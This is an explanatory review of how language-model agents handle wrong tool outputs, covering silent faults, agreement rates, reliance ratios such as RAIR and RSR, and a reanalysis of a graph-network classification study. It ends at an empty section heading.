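# Measuring whether language-model agents accept, check or override wrong tool outputs

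## What it means for an agent to rely on a tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, works on a task by calling other software, known as tools. A tool may be a web search, a program that runs code, a database query, or a second language model that reads a document and returns a summary. Tools supply facts that were missing from the model's training and do calculations that the model does badly on its own. They also make the agent's answers depend on information it did not produce. A search can return an outdated page, and a query can return a figure from the wrong row. A small number of recent experiments have examined how agents handle such errors. Many of the ideas behind these experiments come from older studies of pilots, ships' crews and doctors working with automated aids.

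### One pass through the loop

Most agents work in a loop. The model reads the task, writes its reasoning and issues a tool call in a fixed format. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the tool output to the text the model reads next. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) dates the spread of this pattern to ReAct, a method that interleaved reasoning with tool calls.

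*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that corrupts tool outputs on purpose. A user asks which store had the highest revenue. The model reasons that it needs the sales table and calls a tool that reads the file. The tool should return Store B, with $450,000, but it returns Store A with the same figure. The model reads this and answers "Store A".

Nothing failed in that pass by the usual standards of software. The call was valid, the tool ran, and the output had the expected form. The amount is correct, so a test of whether it is positive or falls in a sensible range would find no error. The sales table still holds the right pair. But as Tao and Yin point out, the agent lacks evidence that ties the amount to the right store.

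An agent can respond to a tool's output in three ways. It accepts the output if it uses it in its final answer. It overrides the output if its final answer departs from it, perhaps because the output conflicts with something the model learned in training. (Some papers use "override" for the reverse, when the tool's output replaces the model's own answer.) It verifies the output if it gathers new evidence before answering. In the revenue case, that would mean opening the raw rows and looking up which store is listed with $450,000.

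After verifying a tool's output, an agent still has to accept or override it, and can get that decision wrong. Not every extra tool call verifies the output, because the agent may repeat the same computation, inspect unrelated rows, or return to the source of the original error.

Real tasks often take many tool calls, and an agent that accepts a wrong value early can carry it into later ones. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that, as of February 2026, leading systems were still poor at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

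### Faults with and without an error message

Some faults produce an error message, for example when the service times out, the tool no longer exists, or a parameter is unknown because someone renamed a field. The agent only has to read the message to notice the fault. A silent fault is a wrong tool output that looks normal and carries no error message, like the mislabelled store.

The word "silent" in this sense goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024), which objected that most tool-use methods assumed that correct inputs guarantee correct outputs and that errors come with explicit signals. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, defines the term more narrowly. It counts an incorrect intermediate value as a silent error, such as a stale price, a changed number, or the name of a product that closely resembles the right one. It excludes mistakes in the agent's own planning or reasoning.

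An output can be wrong even when the tool itself works. The agent's request usually passes through a wrapper, which is code that translates the request, and then through an interface that the wrapper calls. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, treats a silent failure as a property of that whole chain, because the fault can occur anywhere along it. The agent sees only the text that arrives, so the location of the fault makes little difference to it when it reads the output, but matters more to whoever has to repair the system.

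To measure how much the error message matters, Kraishan planted explicit errors and plausible wrong values in the tool results of 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates how often they noticed the planted fault, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparison trials with no planted fault, partly because the test environments produce genuine errors. Subtracting that rate leaves about 32 percentage points for plausible wrong values and about 64 for explicit errors.

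Common benchmarks for tool use don't measure how an agent handles wrong outputs. They test whether it picks a suitable tool, issues a valid call and completes the task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that these benchmarks assume the tool returns correct values. Under that assumption, accepting an output is always right, checking it only adds calls, and overriding it can only do harm. An agent that copies every output therefore earns the same score as one that would have caught a bad one.

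Adding faults to a benchmark solves part of the problem, but a score that records only whether the agent completed the task doesn't show how it handled those faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults transcribed from production incidents and found that corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the episodes where it could track them. About two thirds of those episodes passed anyway. A failing score is also ambiguous because, as Kraishan notes, a trial counts as a failure whether the agent missed the problem or noticed it but found no way around it.

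### Four situations

To judge a response, researchers need to know whether the tool's output is right and whether the model would have been right without it. They establish the second by giving the same model the same item with no tool. This answer, the tool-free baseline, stands in for the model's "own" answer. Since the tool's output and the baseline can each be right or wrong, there are four possible situations.

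| Model without the tool | Tool output | Appropriate response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accept | The agent rejects a correct output |
| Right | Wrong | Override and keep the model's own answer | The tool's error displaces a correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Accept | The agent holds on to its own error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Verify by another route, or tell the user that the answer is uncertain | The agent presents either wrong answer as settled |

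The third row is the reason to give agents tools. Yang and colleagues provide an example of the second row. Without a tool, all 14 models in their main test could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading search results that the researchers had altered to say so.

The revenue example belongs in the last row because the tool's answer is wrong and the model has no reliable answer of its own. A model that has never seen the sales table can only guess the store, so overriding the tool from memory would most likely replace one error with another. The model can reliably find the right store only by checking the raw rows.

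Research on how people take advice has paid less attention to this last row. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several naming schemes for the case where a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and still ends up right. One scheme calls this appropriate reliance, another calls it beneficial under-reliance, and a third has no name for it. A widely used pair of measures, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, counts only cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse. Leaving out cases where both were wrong is partly justified when the only choice is between one's own answer and the advice, but an agent that can make another tool call has more options.

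The last row also combines two cases. If a question has only two possible answers, a model and a tool that are both wrong must agree, so there is no conflict that might prompt a check. On open questions, they can give different wrong answers.

This classification depends on knowing the correct answer, which the agent does not, so it cannot tell which row it is in. Suppose the question has a single correct answer and the tool's output contradicts what the model would have said. That rules out only the first row, and the appropriate response differs in each of the other three, so further evidence is especially useful. If there is no contradiction, either both are right or both share the same error. An agent with a generally dependable tool may then reasonably accept the output and move on, though it will sometimes be wrong. A single accepted error is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement,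 so experimenters look at how acceptance varies over many items, some with right outputs and some with wrong ones.

### Ideas from research on people and automation

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They said false alarms commonly cause disuse. In the table above, an agent misuses the tool when it gives up a correct answer for the tool's error, and disuses it when it keeps its own wrong answer despite a correct output.

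*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

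A related term is automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue instead of actively seeking and weighing information. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both kinds apply fairly well to agents. Answering "Store A" is an error of commission. An agent commits an error of omission if it passes a flawed file as safe because a code scanner reported nothing.

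*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions. The monitor was right about 94% of the time. Skitka told the students who had it that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The monitor failed to announce six events, of which these students missed 2.44 on average, while the students without a monitor missed 0.18. On six other events, the monitor recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the students with the monitor did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An aid can therefore raise the total score while introducing new errors that the total alone doesn't reveal.

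Skill at a task only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

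To describe appropriate reliance, Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They call the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do calibration, and they call how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability resolution. Resolution matters more for single outputs, because someone who knows that Skitka's monitor is right 94% of the time is well calibrated to it but may still have no idea which of its recommendations are wrong. Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres, did distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, but poorly. They followed the aid in 75.3% of the trials where it was right and in 56.6% of those where it was wrong.

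Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, apply these concepts to a language model that uses a program to analyse code for vulnerabilities. This step is easier to defend because over-reliance concerns what someone does, not what they feel, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Researchers can therefore count how often a model repeats a wrong output without deciding whether it trusts anything.

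Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can run a model on the same item with and without the tool, and nothing carries over from one run to the other. A person who has worked through a problem with an aid cannot afterwards approach it fresh without one. Skitka therefore needed separate groups, and her errors of commission had no unaided counterpart, because the unaided group received no recommendations to follow. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students with correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts, but each student saw a different patient scenario under each condition. Yang and colleagues, who tested models, ran every item three times without a tool and counted it as one the model could answer if at least two of the three responses were correct. They could then identify the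 items on which a corrupted output had displaced a correct answer.

The tool-free baseline estimates what a model tends to answer, but it does not show that the model had arrived at that answer in the run where it read the tool's output. Models usually sample their words partly at random, and Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

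In selective verification, an agent checks or rejects tool outputs more often when they are wrong or risky, and bases its answer on what it finds. In inherited deference, an agent follows the tool whether the tool is right or wrong, so it repeats the tool's errors. Neither term is established in the literature.

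## Why agreement with the tool says little about judgement

The simplest measure of how far an agent relies on its tool is the agreement rate, the share of all items on which the agent's final answer equals the tool's output, whether or not that output is right. Anyone can compute it from logs without knowing the correct answers, which probably explains much of its appeal. Studies of people use it too. Of the 22 studies covered in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight report how often people agreed with an AI's advice and eight report how often they switched their answer after seeing it. The review notes that neither figure shows whether people followed the advice when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

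### Agreement without deference

Suppose a tool is right on a share p of items, and an agent that never looks at the tool's output is right on a share q. Each question has one right answer and K wrong ones. Assume that the two make their errors independently, and that each picks among the wrong answers with equal probability. They agree whenever both are right, which happens on a share pq of items. When both are wrong, they agree one time in K. So:

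agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / K

With two options there is only one wrong answer, so K is 1. If the tool and the agent are each right 90% of the time, and the agent ignores the tool completely, they are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

| Tool accuracy | Agent accuracy | Agreement with 2 options | With 4 options | With 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.6% |
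| 90% | 90% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| 99% | 95% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Adding answer options makes it rare for two sources to choose the same wrong answer, but they still agree whenever both are right. The agreement rate between accurate sources therefore hardly changes.

The formula comes from work on comparing classifiers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used the two-option form to test whether image classifiers and people make errors on the same pictures. They counted any two wrong answers as a match. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) divided the second term among the wrong options, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

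When the tool is itself a language model, its errors are probably not independent of the agent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

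Shared errors can greatly increase agreement between two models, even when neither copies the other. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions agree on about 65% of them if they err independently. If they fail on exactly the same questions and pick the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they agree on 92%. Most real pairs will fall somewhere between these figures.

Two agents can agree with a tool equally often but differ in how well they judge its outputs. Suppose each question has two options and the tool is right 90% of the time. One agent copies the tool on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently, with 90% accuracy. It agrees with the tool on 91% of questions and gets 90% right. Another agent accepts every right output and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. It also agrees with the tool on 91% of questions, but it gets 99% right.

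A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the remainder by the largest value it could have taken:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that kappa equals the probability of copying if the copier draws its remaining responses from the same distribution as its source. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, this means that those remaining responses must be as accurate as the source's. The random copier above meets this condition. Its expected agreement is 82% and its observed agreement is 91%, so kappa is 0.5, which matches the share it copied. The selective agent is more accurate than its tool, so expected agreement rises to 89.2% and kappa falls to 0.17. Read as a copying rate, that would suggest the agent hardly used the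 tool, although it accepted the tool's output on 91% of items. Kappa also does not distinguish copying from shared errors, and it is noisy. In the paper's simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

Another remedy is to exclude items where the agent and the tool would have agreed anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the adviser's recommendation when it differs from the decision-maker's own. Applying this definition to an agent requires knowing how it would answer each item without the tool. This removes coincidental agreement but doesn't show whether following the tool was a good idea.

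### Agents with a graph neural network as a tool

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) drew a strong conclusion from an agreement rate. Their agents assigned each scientific paper to one of 40 classes, given its title and abstract cut off at 500 characters. The papers came from a citation network of about 169,000 papers. The tool was a graph neural network, which classifies a paper using its own features and the papers linked to it by citation. They trained the tool and then froze it.

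They compared four arrangements:

- An agent with the graph network as its tool. It could make three kinds of call, which returned a predicted class with a confidence, an anomaly score, and the probability of a link to a given neighbour. The tool description told the agent that a higher anomaly score meant the network was more likely to be wrong.
- An agent with a neighbour lookup. This returned up to ten linked papers, with the correct class of each one that was in the training data, and could also return the number of links.
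- The graph network alone.
- The language model alone, with only the paper's text.

The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, limited to 5,000 tokens and six tool calls per paper. Wang and Vemuri sorted the test papers into three groups by the share of their neighbours in the same class: under 30%, 30% to 70%, and 70% or above. Papers in the first group are hard for a method that relies on neighbours. For the main results, they ran the 7-billion-parameter model five times, retraining the network and drawing 50 papers per group each time.

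| Neighbours in the same class | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent with neighbour lookup | Model alone | Oracle | Agreement of agent and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 97.6% |
| 70% and above | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 99.2% |

The figures are accuracies, except in the last column. The oracle is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever either of the two agents or the model on its own gives one. The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the tool-using agent's. It is 12 points in the hardest group, 18 in the middle group and 22 in the easiest.

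In 83% of queries, the agent with the network made exactly one call. It read the predicted class and answered, never requesting the score meant to warn it of errors. Its answers matched the model's tool-free answers on only 17% to 37% of papers. Wang and Vemuri call such an agent a parrot and conclude that it exercises no judgement over the tool.

The 17% to 37% agreement rate needs the same care as any other. Two independent sources, one as accurate as the tool-using agent and the other as accurate as the model alone, would agree on about 6%, 10% and 30% of papers in the three groups. Much of the mismatch therefore reflects how rarely the model was right on its own, and random variation between runs will have added to it.

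### What 97.6% agreement does establish

Agreement does put a floor under the number of errors an agent takes over, provided the tool's accuracy is known. Call the agreement rate a. Right outputs can account for at most a share p of all items, because the tool is right no more often than that. Any agreement beyond p must come from wrong outputs that the agent accepted. Wrong outputs make up 1 − p of the items, so:

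share of wrong outputs accepted ≥ (a − p) / (1 − p)

In the hardest group, a is 0.976 and p is 0.30, which gives 0.676 / 0.70, or about 0.97. The agent accepted at least 97% of the network's errors there, at least 96% in the middle group and at least 97% in the easiest. (This share of wrong outputs is the adoption rate, which other experiments measure directly.)

The same agreement rate would mean much less with a better tool:

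| Tool accuracy | Least share of wrong outputs accepted, at 97.6% agreement |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 71% | 92% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 97.6% or more | 0% |

If a tool is right 97.6% of the time and an agent agrees with it 97.6% of the time, the agent may have rejected every error or accepted nearly all of them. The agreement rate is therefore least useful for accurate tools, which are the ones people are most likely to deploy.

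Wang and Vemuri's network was wrong often enough for the bound to be informative. Since the agent cannot have accepted more than 100% of the right outputs, it accepted right outputs at most about four percentage points more often than wrong ones in any group, so it barely distinguished between them, if at all.

Coincidence cannot explain this result either. The agent's final answer differed from the tool-free answer on at least 63% of papers, and from the network's on at most 2.4%. So the network and the unaided model disagreed on at least about 60% of papers. Even if the agent departed from the network only on these papers, it still followed the network on about 96% of them, which is a reliance level of at least 0.96 by Guo and colleagues' definition.

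### Whether copying was a mistake

An agent's failure to tell right outputs from wrong ones does not necessarily mean that copying the tool was a bad policy. In every group the network scored higher than the model's own answer (0.30 against 0.16, 0.44 against 0.20, and 0.71 against 0.42), so an agent that had to choose between always copying the network and always trusting itself should have copied.

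*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome grading counts each accepted error as a failure. Strategy grading counts reliance as appropriate if it follows whichever party is expected to do better, given what was known at the time. Fok and Weld's example is a person who is right 60% of the time, with an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the adviser, and the adviser turns out to be wrong, the reliance is inappropriate under outcome grading, which seems absurd. Wang and Vemuri's agent did quite well when graded by strategy.

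A sceptic could reasonably give the agent little credit for agreeing with the tool. The published prompts included no record of the network's accuracy or the agent's own. The agent saw a confidence value with each predicted class, but nothing in the results shows that it used these values. An agent that copies every tool would have looked just as sensible here, because this tool happened to be better than the model.

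Wang and Vemuri also gave the network to two 7-billion-parameter models from other families, Mistral and OLMo-2, using an English prompt. These models agreed with the network less often, on 53% and 60% of papers, and were right on 32% and 36%. The network alone was right on 49%. The lower agreement rates did not reflect better judgement, since both models would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the network's output.

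The strongest evidence that the Qwen agent went wrong seems to come from the easiest group, where the neighbour lookup reached 0.81 and the network only 0.71. Wang and Vemuri write that the agent had better alternatives "available and unused", and name the lookup as one of them. But according to their description of the protocol, only the other agent had the lookup. The agent with the network could ask for a class, an anomaly score or a link probability, but it could not retrieve its neighbours' classes, so it could not have used the lookup instead.

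The agent did have its own reading of the text. The published figures don't show how much of the 22-point gap in this group came from that reading, but they do imply a minimum. The unaided model was right on 42% of these papers. It gave the same answer as the tool-using agent on at most 37%, so both can have been right on at most 37%. The unaided model was therefore right, and the agent with the network wrong, on at least about 5% of these papers.

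The agent's failure to read the anomaly score is harder to excuse, because it had calls left and a description of what the score meant. Still, a warning that the network is probably wrong helps only if the agent has a better answer, and in the hardest group the agent's own answer was right 16% of the time. Wang and Vemuri do not report how well the score predicted the network's errors.

### How much of the gap a selector could recover

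An oracle gap appears whenever several imperfect sources are right on different items. If the two agents and the unaided model had the accuracies in the table and succeeded independently, the oracle would reach about 0.48, 0.73 and 0.97 in the three groups, higher than the 0.41, 0.62 and 0.93 that Wang and Vemuri found. The oracle also uses the right answers to choose among the sources, so every lucky guess counts as a success. A positive gap shows that a better combination exists, but not that anyone could find it.

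Guo and colleagues avoid this by setting a lower target. Their baseline is the better of two policies, always following the adviser or always following yourself. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the same information as the real one and follows whichever source is more likely to be right on each item. They split the shortfall from that benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the adviser too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items. An agent that accepts everything has only reliance loss, because it doesn't choose which items to accept.

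Wang and Vemuri partly estimated such a benchmark. They began with a simple gate outside the agent, which sent a paper to the neighbour lookup if the known classes of its neighbours were uniform enough, and to the network otherwise. The gate raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 in the easiest group, closing about half the gap to the oracle, but cut it from 0.44 to 0.41 in the middle group and from 0.29 to 0.18 in the hardest. Accuracy over all papers fell from 0.481 to 0.475. An earlier single run had suggested a gain of 0.07, which disappeared over five runs.

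The researchers then trained a router on four features: the uniformity of the neighbours' classes, the network's confidence, the number of links, and the disagreement among neighbours. It scored 0.496, no better than a gate with a retuned threshold, which scored 0.499. To find out whether the routers or the features limited the score, the researchers estimated how well any rule based on these features could do. One estimate, which used whichever source had done best on the 31 most similar papers in the other runs, was 0.537. A coarser method gave 0.508. The oracle scored 0.656.

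These features could recover roughly 3 to 6 of the 17.5 points between the agent and the oracle, or between one sixth and one third. The agent's failing is therefore much smaller than the oracle gap suggests, and even this gain depends partly on the neighbour lookup that the agent lacked. But the estimate could be too low, because the features left out the anomaly score and the paper's text, either of which might have helped. Wang and Vemuri call the figure an empirical ceiling and do not rule out that other features could raise it.

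A repeat of the 7-billion experiment used WikiCS, a set of about 11,700 linked Wikipedia articles on computer science in 10 classes, with three runs and 40 articles per group in each. The agent agreed with the tool on 96% to 100% of articles. The oracle gap was again positive in every group of every run, but the pattern reversed, and the gap was now largest in the hardest group, at 23 points. In that group the neighbour lookup scored 0.38 and the tool-using agent 0.25. In the easiest group the gap was only 3 points. The agent copied the tool on every article in that group and was right on 96% of them, so its perfect agreement includes only about five cases where the tool was wrong. The four features could recover about 12% to 14% of the gap, even less than before.

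### Model size, model family and the prompt

Wang and Vemuri's title also claims that stronger models defer more. Averaged over the three groups, agreement rose from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The smallest model, at 0.5 billion, had low agreement because it hardly managed to call the tool. The researchers acknowledge that the rise from 3 to 7 billion is within the noise, so the only evidence for the trend is the difference between two small models, at 1.5 and 3 billion.

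A less worrying possibility is that the contrast arose because the larger models were better at reading the tool's output and reporting it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was between 12 and 28 points less accurate than the network it consulted, so when it departed from the tool's answer, its own answer was seldom better. Agreement may therefore have risen with competence, whether or not judgement improved.

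The oracle gap also grew between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the increase was clear only in the easiest group, where it went from 12 points to 22. The agents at the two sizes copied the network almost equally often, but the alternatives had improved. At 7 billion, the agent with the neighbour lookup outperformed the network for the first time. The oracle gap therefore depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as the agent's behaviour.

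The prompt, which told agents to call tools and gather evidence before answering, may also have contributed. Wang and Vemuri accept that it encouraged the call itself, and say their result is about what the agent did with the output. But the instruction could also have suggested that the tool should be believed, and they did not test a prompt that warned of errors. They did rule out the prompt's language as a cause. The main prompts were in Chinese, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the network just as often, on 98% of papers, when the prompts were in English.

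Yang and colleagues planted plausible errors in the tools of newer models and found that between 35.5% and 68.0% of the errors reached the final answer, depending on the tool. Near-total copying may therefore be specific to these Qwen models on a task they do badly on their own.

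## Measures that depend on who was right

An agreement rate combines items where the agent should have followed the tool with items where it should not have. The obvious fix is to count the two kinds separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used pair of ratios for this, designed for people taking advice from a classifier. The ratios also work fairly well for agents, though using the agent's answer without the tool as a baseline creates some problems that using a person's first answer does not.

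### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In this procedure, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. To rule out coincidental agreement, Schemmer and colleagues use only the items where either the initial answer or the advice was right, but not both:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (person wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (person wrong, advice right)

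relative self-reliance (RSR) = (person right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (person right, advice wrong)

Each bracket is the number of items that meet its conditions. A person who copies all advice has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never changes an answer has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will score 1 on both in practice, partly because some of an adviser's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

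The ratios leave out cases where the person's initial answer and the advice were both wrong but the person's final answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues regard these cases as collaboration, which may be valuable but isn't reliance.

The two ratios also show whether a person with advice does better than the advice alone. Let CA be the number of items where only the advice was right, and IA the number where only the person was. The person beats a copier if:

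RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

The left side is the number of bad recommendations the person corrected, and the right side is the number of good ones the person rejected. The condition assumes that the person's initial answer stays the same when the advice matches it. By the same reasoning, the person does better with advice than without it if RAIR × CA is greater than (1 − RSR) × IA.

### Carrying the ratios over to agents

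For an agent, the tool-free baseline takes the place of the initial answer, and the tool's output takes the place of the advice. Two further ratios concern wrong outputs only:

adoption rate = (tool wrong, final answer equals the tool's output) / (tool wrong)

displacement rate = (baseline right, tool wrong, final answer equals the tool's output) / (baseline right, tool wrong)

All four ratios cover only items where the agent saw the output. Yang and colleagues, for example, count a case only if the planted content appeared in a tool response, because their agents wrote their own search queries and could miss it. Without this restriction, an agent that seldom calls its tool would appear to resist the tool's errors. The restriction means readers also need to know how often the agent called the tool, since it may skip the tool on the very items where it is most confident.

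People who first answer a question alone may be anchored to that answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. A separate baseline run avoids the problem, but the problem would return if a researcher asked the agent to answer first and then gave it the tool in the same run.

The name "self-reliance" is slightly misleading for agents. RSR depends only on whether the final answer is right, so an agent that doubts the output and finds the right answer in another source scores the same as one that ignores the tool.

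The displacement rate and RSR share a denominator. If a question has only two possible answers, the displacement rate is 1 minus RSR. On an open question, the agent may end on a third answer that is also wrong. Suppose the right product is 408, the tool returns 448, and the agent distrusts this and answers 418. It has lost the right answer without adopting the tool's. So:

1 − RSR = displacement rate + share of items that end on a third, wrong answer

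If an agent adopts the tool's error on 15 of 30 such items, keeps the right answer on 12 and gives a third answer on 3, its displacement rate is 0.50 and its RSR is 0.40.

This equation assumes that the final answer is a single value. In one of Yang and colleagues' conditions, a sub-agent's summary kept all its true claims but also included a false one. An agent that repeats the whole summary adopts the false claim without displacing a true one.

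### Two agents with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical set of 200 items, the model alone is right on 60% and the tool is right on 70%. Two agents, A and B, each follow the tool on 160 of the items.

| Baseline | Tool | Items | A follows the tool | B follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 20 | 18 |

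Assume that an agent gives its baseline answer whenever it departs from the tool. Where both are wrong, it is then wrong either way.

| Measure | A | B | An agent that copies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1 |
| RSR | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Adoption rate | 67% | 37% | 100% |
| Displacement rate | 67% | 13% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 82% | 70% |

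Each agent overrode the tool 40 times. Ten of A's overrides kept a right answer, 20 discarded a right tool output, and 10 made no difference. For B, the counts were 26, 2 and 12. A is less accurate than the copier, so it would have scored higher by never overriding, though it still scores five points higher than the model working alone.

The adoption rate alone would make B look worse than it should, because 18 of the 22 wrong outputs B accepted came on items where its own answer was also wrong. A accepted two thirds of the tool's errors whether or not it could have answered the question itself.

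### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how observers pick out faint signals from noise, can describe how A and B differ. Suppose each tool output leaves the agent with some degree of belief that it is right. Right outputs tend to produce stronger belief than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The agent accepts an output if its belief exceeds a threshold. If the threshold falls, the agent accepts more right outputs and more wrong ones. The threshold represents the agent's readiness to accept, and the distance between the two ranges represents its discrimination.

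On the 80 items where exactly one source was right, RAIR is the share of right outputs accepted and the displacement rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple measure of discrimination. It is −7 percentage points for A, which accepted 60% of the right outputs and 67% of the wrong ones, and 83 points for B. The standard index, d′, first converts each share into a z-score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations:

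d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

d′ is −0.18 for A and 2.86 for B. The threshold, calculated as minus the average of the two z-scores, is −0.34 for A and −0.32 for B. The agents are almost equally ready to accept an output, and differ almost entirely in how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

Over all 200 items, A accepted 86% of right outputs and 67% of wrong ones. This 19-point gap makes A look better than it is, because it comes entirely from the 90 items where the model would have given the tool's answer anyway.

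An agent that accepts outputs at random at rate r has an RAIR of r and an RSR of 1 − r, so it can reach any value on either ratio alone without judging the outputs. An agent shows signs of telling correct outputs from wrong ones only when the two ratios sum to more than 1.

The experiment that introduced the ratios shows how easily one of them misleads. Schemmer and colleagues had usable data from 199 participants, who each labeled 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. About half the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier.

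Without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. With two possible labels, this means that participants switched to the advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their initial answer in both cases, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

With explanations, RAIR rose to 39% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell by about two points, which was not significant. These results do not justify the researchers' conclusion that people hadn't simply followed the advice more often, which they based on the claim that doing so would have lowered RSR significantly. Discrimination rose from about 1 point to about 8, but the standard error of that rise is about 6 points, based on the reported test statistics and treating the two ratios as independent. The data are therefore compatible with either an improvement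 in discrimination or no improvement.

A direct test of whether an intervention improves discrimination compares its effect on adherence to right advice with its effect on adherence to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised adherence to right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the overriding of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, not a significant change. But the effect on adherence did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39), and the paper warns against reading the result as better discrimination.

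Sometimes an intervention shifts people's threshold for accepting advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People seem to have become readier to accept both correct and incorrect advice, though the estimates are imprecise, with an interval for the fall in RSR of 1.0% to 24.6%.

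Reports therefore need to include both error types, but often include only one. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, thirteen report over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and eight report under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Ten report RAIR, which partly fills the gap. If a study measured only over-reliance, an intervention that made people reject all advice would appear completely successful. Yang and colleagues guard against this by reporting accuracy with correct tool outputs alongside the adoption rate. One of their prompts, which asked agents to compare outputs with their prior knowledge, lowered adoption in web search but also lowered accuracy when the search results were right.

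### A benchmark that penalises overrides

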